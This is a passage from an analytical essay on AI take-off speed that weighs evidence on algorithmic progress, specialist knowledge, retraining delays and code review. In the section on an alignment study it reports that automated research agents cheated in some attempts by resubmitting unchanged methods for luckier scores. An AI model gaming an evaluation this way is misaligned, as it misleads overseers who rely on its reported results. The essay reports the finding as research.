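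Both descriptions could be true, since a training run on many more chips needs a lot of small fixes to work at all. Neither includes a deep insight between the two models, so this stage of progress gives little support to Yudkowsky's expectation that insights would drive each big advance. The central idea, the Transformer, is a separate case, and researchers have now measured how much this 2017 network design contributed.

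### Taking the improvements out again

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of published results to estimate how much training methods had improved. They concluded that by 2023 a developer could reach a given level of performance with about 22,000 times less computation than in 2012. We can't tell from this overall figure whether the gain came from a few large discoveries or many small ones.

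Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied this question by replacing one component at a time in a small modern Transformer with an older version and measuring how much more computation the network then needed to predict text equally well. If it needs twice as much, the newer component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

No single component they tested at this size was worth as much as a factor of 2, and most were worth less than 1.5. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the gain from the move to the Transformer itself, suggests a total of 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes, they measured only 7.9. They then added estimates from other research for three things they hadn't tested:

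| Source of improvement | Gain in training efficiency at small scale |
|---|---|
| All the changes tested, combined | 7.9 times |
| Mixture of experts (using only part of the network for each word) | About 2 times |
| Better training data | About 3 times |
| Better ways of splitting text into tokens | About 1.6 times |
| Product | About 76 times |

This is almost 300 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some improvements help more in larger training runs, so they trained networks of several sizes and compared how quickly each design improved as they increased computation.

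The important comparison was with the LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017, which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times, and at the scale of 2023, replacing the LSTM with even an early Transformer cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. But when Gundlach and colleagues gave a Transformer older versions of four components, it improved with scale almost exactly as the modern one did, so the newer versions of those components help by about the same factor at every size.

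Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grows with scale, which is in how developers split a fixed budget between a larger network and more training data. An influential rule from 2020 gave too much of the budget to the network. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected it with a rule known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction is worth a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023.

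Together, they account for a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly twelve doublings. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule contributed more than ten of those doublings (88 per cent), and the Transformer alone contributed 72 per cent.

This is the kind of example Hanson asked for, a choice of architecture that made a huge difference compared with a reasonable alternative. It counts against premise 2, at least for the efficiency of this stage of training. But it also supports Hanson's view of hardware. The same design multiplied efficiency by 8 at one scale and by hundreds at another, so most of its benefit depended on the growth in computing power. On the computers available when Yudkowsky made his ten-insight guess, the best idea of the following decade would have looked much more ordinary.

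### How far to trust the 88 per cent

The experiments used small networks, with at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their trends to training runs starting at about 10¹⁶ calculations and extended them to 1.3 × 10²², about 1.3 million times as many. A slight error in the slope makes a large difference over that range. When they made the difference in slope between Transformers and LSTMs 25 per cent larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might close part of the gap.

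Their total still falls short of the older estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap may come from better data, errors in the trends, or many small improvements that nobody counted. If those improvements explain most of it, small discoveries contributed more than the 88 per cent figure suggests.

The measure also leaves out some of what small discoveries contribute. Gundlach and colleagues note that several components with little effect on efficiency make training more stable and reliable. A network without such a component needs slightly more computation in a small experiment, but it might fail to train at all in a large run. This is Hanson's point that big ideas need small ones, and it is a good reason not to treat 12 per cent as the full contribution of everything else.

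The study covers only the initial training of models up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models improved performance about as much as ten times more initial training would have, although reasoning models cost a lot more to run. The switch looks like another large step, but the last few per cent of performance that Lambert described in post-training comes from much smaller steps.

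### Large discoveries need large computers

If progress depends on a few large discoveries, a fast take-off should be more likely, because one team could find them without solving thousands of other problems first. The results on scale make this less certain. If the best ideas look modest in cheap experiments, a lab may not recognise them until it pays for expensive ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some ideas make small models worse and large ones better. A lab that tests everything on small models would discard such ideas.

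For example, later researchers found that the rule Chinchilla replaced was wrong partly because it was based on small models. Correcting it was one of the two most valuable changes in the period, and finding the correction took larger experiments.

Many small discoveries might suit an AI workforce very well, because twenty million automated researchers could test thousands of minor changes at once if they had enough chips. Premise 2 therefore implies a slow take-off only when combined with the premises about specialists, dissemination and sequence, which would explain why so many workers couldn't make these discoveries quickly. However, the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested overlap and give a combined improvement of less than tenfold. A lab might use up such improvements within months and then have to wait for more computing power before it could find or use the next large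 one.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this problem, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them. Economic models usually multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of training compute instead, so algorithms ten times as good make AI ten times as capable. Suppose that, in the extreme version, a lab has only enough compute for algorithms twice as good as its current ones, and its AI researchers find some that are ten times as good. Its models become only twice as capable, and the lab needs more chips to get the rest of the gain.

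The dependence on scale also makes past progress a less reliable guide, because a developer could report exponential progress in algorithms for years without discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more computing power each year. Its methods seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. They show no improvement over time when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they stay twice as efficient at every scale.

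### Size and generality

Discoveries also differ in how many tasks they help with, and people in this debate often confuse that with size. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. The gain was very large but limited to Go. A better normalisation method, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, saves less than half the computation, but it can help both networks that write code and networks that recognise speech.

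*What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) treats size and breadth as separate, saying that very large, or "lumpy", advances are rare and that advances that broadly improve abilities are also rare. If size and breadth were independent, a discovery that was both large and broad would be extremely unusual. One reader objected that they probably go together, because an AI that became better at improving itself would make fast progress at everything else. The Transformer fits this objection. Its inventors designed it for translation, but it also worked for images, speech and computer code. One case can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a single team can make a discovery that is both large and broad.

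For recursive self-improvement, how widely an improvement applies may matter more than how large it is. A large gain in Go does nothing for the next problem in AI research, whereas a small gain in a general method can make a model slightly better at every such problem. Fifteen general improvements of 20 per cent each would make training about 15 times as efficient if they multiplied perfectly, and about 6 times as efficient if they overlapped as much as the changes that Gundlach and colleagues combined. Premise 2 claims only that no single improvement is decisive. That would be true of these fifteen, but together they could still speed up research considerably.

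Most advances in AI are small, but it is less clear that this limits how fast AI can improve. Many small advances are general enough to build on one another, and two large ones supplied most of the measured gain in training efficiency. Two large discoveries in eleven years are too few to show how often such discoveries come, or whether millions of automated researchers would find the next one sooner.

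## Whether each step needs its own specialists

Premise 3 of the bottleneck argument is that each intelligence-amplification problem needs its own specialists. Twenty million automated researchers would help little with a problem that required expertise none of them had.

The premise that each step needs its own specialists is hard to dispute for human science. Whether it also holds for AI depends on why people specialise.

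### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that researchers must learn existing knowledge before they can build on it, and that this learning takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

Knowledge can't be handed over the way a factory can, so each new researcher starts out knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As a field grows, its researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower part of the field, which makes them depend on colleagues. The microprocessor is an example of this dependence. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip design. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

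Jones looked for this burden in 2.1 million U.S. patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors by matching names and postcodes against a public website.

| What Jones measured | Trend |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Up 35 per cent, from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period |
| Age at first patent | Up by about 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Down by about 6 per cent per decade |

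The age figures are the weakest, because the inventors whose birth dates he found weren't a random sample. The other two trends appear in nearly every technological category he examined. Teams grew in all 36, and lone inventors became less likely to change field in 34.

Across fields, teams are larger where patents build on more earlier patents, averaging 2.91 inventors for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors in almost every field get their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required far more study than another for the same income, so they study for about as long in every field and learn a smaller share of the fields where there is more to learn.

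In Jones's model, the time a researcher spends in education depends on *b* × *D*, where *D* is how much there is to know in a field and *b* is the breadth that one researcher masters. If *D* doubles and people study no longer than before, *b* halves. The number of ideas a researcher has is proportional to *b* raised to some power. If that power were a half (an invented figure), researchers with half the breadth would each have about 29 per cent fewer ideas. A country could then employ many more researchers without growing faster, which is roughly what Jones says happened in the leading economies.

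This suggests a second explanation for the eighteenfold rise in the researchers needed to double a chip's density. Chips may have become harder to improve, or each engineer may now know a smaller part of a much larger subject. Jones allows that both could be true. Machines would also face the first problem, but they would face the second only if they shared our limits on learning.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

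Even unlimited time to read would not make someone an expert in every field, because experts leave things out of what they write. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Descriptions of it were in print, but none of them got a laser working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working one.

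The successful laboratories picked up tacit knowledge, unwritten know-how that people usually learn by working with someone who has it. A model trained on every published paper about lasers would have been in the same position as the laboratories that had only read the papers.

The other way to acquire such know-how is trial and error, which is much harder in some fields than in others. A model that writes training code can run it and try again within the hour, but one that designs lasers needs someone to build them. Tacit knowledge should therefore be a much smaller obstacle in AI software than in chip factories.

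### Buying expertise instead of acquiring it

In discussing take-off, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) noted in *Self-improving AI* that people need years to grow up and then about a decade to become expert in any field, including AI programming. He also doubted that one human-level AI could improve itself without limit, since no individual human does. The scientific community has no such obvious limit, because when one researcher gets stuck in a mistaken view, another may not. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that any take-off would be slower than people imagined.

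An AI that lacks an expert's skill could also pay for it. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* considers the economics of a single human-level AI. It divides a rate of improvement among the 30,000 people whose combined effort produces it, giving each a coefficient of 0.00002. The total is 0.6, or 60 per cent a year if the unit is annual growth, which is close to Moore's law. At that individual rate, an AI working alone on its own design would hardly improve. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* attributes to Hall a related argument that a machine which has to earn its living can spare only a small part of its resources for self-improvement.

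If trade is a faster route than self-improvement, the AI can improve only about as fast as its suppliers do. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that an AI can run ahead of everyone else only if self-improvement is its fastest way to improve, and that if trade is faster, progress in AI stays coupled to progress in the wider economy.

The Foresight Institute's essay includes an exception to its case for trade. Once an AI is large enough to match Moore's law by its own efforts, it should stop trading and work on itself. On the essay's figures, that takes the equivalent of 30,000 people. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million for a single company, more than 600 times as many. With numbers that large, the case for trade depends on whether those 20 million can do what the 30,000 specialists do, and on whether copies of one model think differently enough to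 form a community in Hall's sense.

People who have worked at AI companies disagree about this too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. One who works at a leading AI company thought such companies have good reason to trade with the rest of the world, because they have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". Another, who used to work at one, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would take $1,000,000 in salaries, so a company would gain more by keeping its best models for itself. Both could be right, because a company can keep its best models for its own AI research and still buy knowledge of chips or biology from others.

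### One education, many copies

People face a burden of knowledge because each of them has to learn separately. If a field needs 1,000 specialists and each takes ten years to train, their training takes 10,000 person-years in total, and the field needs as many again when that generation retires. An AI company trains a model once, in a few months, on the literature of every field, and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. A successor model has to be trained from scratch, but a single training run still covers every field.

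Hall's own figures weaken his point about the decade. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times as fast as a person and could take a college course in ten minutes. At that speed, a decade of study would take less than four days. Salamon (2011) concluded that a large population of sped-up AIs need not innovate on a human timescale.

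Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs in which AI became widely useful, and it is the one AI research needs most.

This is a strong reply to Jones, whose mechanism depends on a mind that starts with no knowledge and learns slowly. It is a weaker reply to Collins, because copying an expert system a million times doesn't add anything the first copy lacked.

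### Where expert data runs out

If a model can't learn something from existing text, somebody has to make data to teach it. The news outlet Transformer reported on this problem in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Some of it consists of practice environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

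Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments, told the outlet that the work depends heavily on human experts and that a company which tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems to write the tasks. The supply of these people is limited, and although the company can pay them to work more hours, it can't quickly increase their number.

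Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the need for specialists would slow even the automation of AI research. Researchers learn many skills on the job, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters, and he thinks too much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of the most advanced chips, wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed suspects that an AI company would need months of recordings to begin and that its first attempt to train on them would fail. He suspects such delays would add several years to a take-off.

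Reed's argument covers two shortages that need different remedies. The first is of knowledge that TSMC's engineers have but don't write down, and recordings could capture at least some of it. The second is of knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and recordings can't supply it. Because the second shortage also holds up human specialists, it concerns the pace of experiments and doesn't support premise 3.

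Tom Davidson, whose estimates of the feedback loops appear earlier, made the optimistic case to the outlet. People can learn from far less data than AI needs today. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed vastly more practice. If automated researchers find a learning method as efficient as ours, a small sample from each new field might be enough. The comparison leaves out the years of experience of how things move that a teenager has before the first lesson. Still, a better learning method would ease the data shortage in every field at once, which premise 3 says a single solution can't do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects that models will need enormous amounts of recorded expert work in every field.

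Neither side has a decisive test, because nobody has found such a learning method. But researchers have tested how far current models get without specialist help in AI research, the field where the models should be strongest.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

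An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, including a one-day extension. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments on rented chips, its own computer and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

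The referees rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. David Africa, one of the referees, called one paper's methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent on the other paper had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents knew the literature and had the technical skill, so their failure had another cause. Both referees were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

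The failures came in the decisions between experiments:

- The agents gave up good ideas after weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- They rarely turned back. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats. Their own AI referee never once recommended acceptance, but they went on with the same designs and narrowed their claims.
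- They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the money for running the model, although their papers fell short of their own standard.
- They lost track of instructions, including the page limit, which both papers broke.

Two papers are a very small sample. The referees knew that a machine had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different surrounding software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model caused the failures, though newer models may do better.

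How the agents failed matters more for premise 3 than the marks they received. The two questions come from quite different parts of AI research, yet the agents made the same kinds of mistakes on both. They seem to have lacked good general research habits more than knowledge of a particular field. If a lab taught a model to recognize when a test is too weak to settle a question, the model would presumably do better in both areas.

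### Ten alignment failures

A study at Anthropic had a more favourable result for automated researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). These are not intelligence-amplification problems, since curing a model of sycophancy doesn't make it a better researcher, but the work is post-training, which companies also use to make models more capable.

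For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed, so a model that went from 60 to 80 per cent on a test had closed half of its gap. The agents had to do well on several tests at once without damaging the model's general abilities, and they couldn't just copy a stronger model's answers.

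The best methods improved on the untreated model for all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had published on at least one of the ten behaviours and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

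The study compares a specialist's first try with a long automated search, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a direct contest. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't revise them. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, and because the scores were noisy, its score was partly luck. At 150 methods in 48 hours, the agents would have needed about twenty attempts to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that their early attempts were usually no better. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas. The search won cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

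Chen and colleagues also tested the need for specialists more directly. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same literature, so the result means that a specialist's suggestion added little to what they could get from specialists' publications, not that human ideas are worthless. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although a single run of each kind proves little.

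One general model did this work on ten problems. For each, Chen and colleagues had sought out human researchers with a track record on the particular behaviour, so the result is good evidence against premise 3 for problems of this kind. But human specialists had already done a crucial part of the job by building the tests. Chen and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which people decide what to measure and the agents search for methods that score well.

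The agents are much less useful where no such test exists. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose answers people can't reliably check. Automated researchers could then produce work that looks convincing but has systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues found that the agents in Anthropic's study cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts even though the tests were clear. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

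### Having ideas and judging them

If AI can read the literature and run the experiments, only research taste remains. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 15 of whom distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out. These 15 often expected having ideas to be harder for AI, and many of them said AI lacks creativity.

Two disagreed, and thought that a model could produce any number of ideas but that the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student said this might be hard because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are very valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, while the best ideas are exceptions.

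The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, so the numbers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The disagreement is useful because the two experiments from 2026 bear on it.

On the whole, they support the minority. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents began with much the same hypotheses as the human authors and then discarded them for poor reasons. Chen and colleagues also found they could get more original ideas on demand by rejecting any proposal that an AI judge didn't rate as novel enough. For sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended tests of behaviour, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy but much better in a parallel trial on power seeking, and nobody could tell in advance whether novelty would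 help.

Judging research also takes more than one skill, including finding faults and recognizing which ones are fatal. The AI referees that read the rejected papers found many of the same faults as the human experts. But they listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable AI referees could speed up progress, because a lab could train models to satisfy them. They add that their experiment can't show whether the referees were reliable, since both papers were bad and a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

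### Which expertise is still missing

Knowing the published literature and doing the engineering to test an idea in software used to require a specialist in each field of AI research. One AI model now does both, across fields that a person would need years to enter. For this part of the work, the burden of knowledge is mostly gone, and premise 3 is false.

The the case for each step needing its own specialists is much stronger when the know-how has never been recorded, especially where trial and error means building physical things. A model would also have to learn such know-how separately for each field, since months of recordings from a chip factory would teach it little about growing cells in a laboratory. A take-off could avoid most of this if it relied on software alone, but not if it needed better chips.

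It is harder to tell whether research judgement is one general skill or is specific to each field. The two rejected papers failed in similar ways on dissimilar questions, which suggests a general skill, but two papers are too few to settle this. If the skill is general, a lab that solves it once will have solved it for every field. But if researchers in each field develop their own judgement through long experience, it will be as hard to collect as any other tacit knowledge.

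For now, agents do best where specialists have already turned their judgement into a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of raising such scores and how much is open-ended research. The more of it is open-ended, the more steps still have to wait for a human specialist.

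## How a discovery reaches whoever makes the next one

Once a researcher has solved a problem, the solution has to reach whoever works on the next one. In human science this can take years. The researcher writes a paper, other people find it, and some of them learn the method well enough to use it. Premise 4 of the bottleneck argument is that AI research depends on the same kind of dissemination, meaning that a finding has to reach people, teams, companies or AI systems before they can build on it.

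In-place discovery avoids much of this delay, because the system that finds an improvement applies it to itself or its copies. But a company that runs millions of copies of a model still has to get the finding from one copy to the rest, and some findings can't help any copy until the company trains a new model.

| Route | What has to happen | Rough time now | What automation can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
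| Between copies of a model | One copy saves a note, program or tool, and the others load it | Minutes, plus the time to check it | Nearly all of it |
| Into a new model | Developers build the finding into a training run | About three months for a leading model, less for post-training | The research before the run, and the run itself if training becomes more efficient |
| Between teams in a company | Colleagues review the change, adopt it and learn how it works | Hours to weeks | The writing and much of the checking, but not the time people need to understand it |
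| Between companies | Rivals read about the finding, hire someone who knows it or work it out themselves | Several months | Imitation, if the rival has good models and enough chips |

The times for copies and for teams are only orders of magnitude, since they vary with the size of the change.

### Notes, code and tools

Suppose one copy of a model works out why a certain kind of experiment keeps crashing. It can save the fix as a program in a shared folder, and every other copy can run that program within minutes. Fixes to ordinary software already spread in a similar way. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that people who find a bug in a program report it to the developer, who fixes it for everyone.

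In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect automated researchers to waste less effort duplicating each other's work than human researchers do, because AI systems can share databases but people can't share memories.

A shared folder spreads mistakes as quickly as discoveries. If one copy of an AI gets a good result partly by luck, as agents did in Anthropic's study of alignment failures, a thousand others could build on it before anyone noticed. Checking results is therefore likely to take most of the time when discoveries are shared this way.

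A note also provides instructions but not skill. Today's models are good at established techniques partly because people have written so much about them, and a technique that an AI system has just invented has no such literature. AI may therefore do worse than people on techniques it invents, even if it matches them on techniques it inherited. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought calls this loss a "paradigm tax". A lab can make up for this by having AI generate millions of worked examples of the new technique and training on them, but then the discovery has to be passed on through training, not just through a note.

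Forethought argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration, because every new technique starts with the same disadvantage. That is true if the delay shrinks in proportion to the rest of each step. But if making the examples and training on them always takes at least a month, no step can be shorter than that. With one month added, steps of 12, 6 and 3 months become 13, 7 and 4, so each is still shorter than the last.

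### The retraining delay

Some findings can't be passed to an existing model through notes and require developers to train a new one from scratch. For example, no instructions could have turned an LSTM into a Transformer. The Transformer also supplied most of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, so the most valuable discoveries may be the ones that require this slow retraining.

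A hypothetical example shows how much the route matters. A lab needs two weeks of research to find an improvement, one week to check it and nine weeks to train a model that uses it, so each cycle takes twelve weeks. If automated researchers did the research instantly, the cycle would still take ten weeks, and the lab would complete only 20 per cent more cycles a year. A finding that reaches researchers through shared tools needs no training run, so instant research would cut its cycle from three weeks to one.

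In practice, a lab continues its research while a model trains. If it always has a training run in progress, it gets a new model every nine weeks instead of every twelve. But a finding that arrives at a random moment waits four and a half weeks on average for the next run to start, and nine more for it to finish. Overlapping the work therefore produces models more often but doesn't put a given discovery into use sooner.

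Better training methods can shorten the run itself. If the lab learns to train with half the computation, it can train a more capable model in the same nine weeks, or an equally capable one in four and a half. The shorter run cuts the twelve-week cycle to seven and a half weeks, which saves more time than making all the research instant, but the lab gives up the extra capability it could have had. It also has to keep all the chips busy during the shorter run, which may get harder as runs shrink, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the one before.

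Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this trade to estimate how much retraining would slow a take-off. Davidson estimated, very roughly, that AI software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thought the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. When the lab also has to retrain its models, it needs a sixth doubling, used entirely to halve the length of the training run. Progress still accelerates, but about 20 per cent more slowly.

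Retraining makes a much bigger difference to the most extreme forecasts. If one doubling of software doubled the pace without retraining, it would take two doublings with retraining.

Davidson also built a simple simulation, which produced longer delays. It starts when AI takes over all the research, at a speed that would initially double software efficiency in about two to six weeks. It ends when AI capabilities become infinite, which happens only in the formula, because real systems would reach some limit first.

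| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if the first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulation's delays are longer because it combines very fast research with training runs as long as today's. In the simpler calculation, labs have been shortening their runs for years as research gradually sped up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over. The simulation is the better guide if automation arrives suddenly, and the calculation if it arrives gradually.

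Davidson's central estimate of five doublings lies beyond the slow end of this table. With 100-day training runs, it would presumably imply a take-off of well over two years. But the simulation leaves out improvements that don't need a long training run, such as better post-training and more efficient ways to run a finished model. Forethought presents the analysis as a rough research note, and says these improvements could allow a very fast take-off without retraining from scratch.

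Eth and Davidson explain in their longer report why retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight months. A lab that made training 30 times as efficient could, for example, make its runs a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train larger models.

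This plan works only if research yields large enough gains for progress to accelerate and the lab has enough spare efficiency to keep shortening its runs. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that meeting the first condition may rule out the second, because an efficiency gain used to shorten runs can't also make the researchers more capable. They estimate that the overall effect ranges from no delay to a threefold delay.

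Training runs can't keep shrinking, but a minimum length would not necessarily make a take-off slow. If runs start at two months and shrink by a quarter each time, the ninth takes about six days. A lab that could not shorten its runs below a week would still train about fifty generations of models a year. The more serious doubt is whether a lab could do what nobody has tried, which is to shorten its runs from three months to one week while still making each model a real improvement on the last.

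### More code than people can read

Inside a company, a finding often spreads as code. A programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the shared code. The review catches faults and is also how colleagues learn what has changed. AI can write a change in minutes, so we would expect changes to queue for review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a customer-support software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as created by AI.

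The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for whatever affected the whole company in a given month, they attributed a smaller gain to the tools, a factor of about 1.5. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

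The company's volume of changes tripled, but its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The company coped by skipping some of the human review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

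Human review did slow individual changes. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes of similar size. But total output still rose, because the company let work bypass the reviewers. This is evidence against the simplest version of premise 4, in which a fixed supply of human attention limits every earlier stage of the work.

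Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature, though He and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. These checks would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change two years later. They may also tell us little about AI research, because customers usually notice a broken feature when they try to use it, but a broken experiment may still produce a plausible number.

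People are also reviewing less of the open-source code for AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a fairly small number of very productive people. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who rely most heavily on agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent.

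AI could also help teams learn from each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can write down local knowledge that used to be tacit and lets whoever is in charge take in far more information than before. This is an economic argument, not a measurement, but it makes sense for a research lab, where agents can record every experiment, including the failures that people rarely write up.

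The time a company can save on this route depends largely on how well it wants its staff to understand their own systems. A finding can spread as fast as the tests run if AI tools write, review and merge the changes, but only as fast as people can read if they have to understand each change first. A company in a race will be tempted to give up that understanding, and the customer-support company gave up some of it even though it wasn't in a race.

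### Would one system pull far ahead?

The longest route, between companies, is the subject of an old dispute about locality, or whether a take-off would happen inside a single project or across the whole economy. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) traced the idea of a local take-off to a more general mistake. He thought futurists kept imagining economic self-sufficiency (autarky) where it was unlikely, in space colonies, in tiny factories that could build anything, and in a small group whose sudden technical advances let it take over the world. People are rich because of a worldwide division of labour, and he doubted that anyone would give that up. A small group working alone may be getting more capable, but so is a small group that trades with everybody else, and the trading group starts far ahead.

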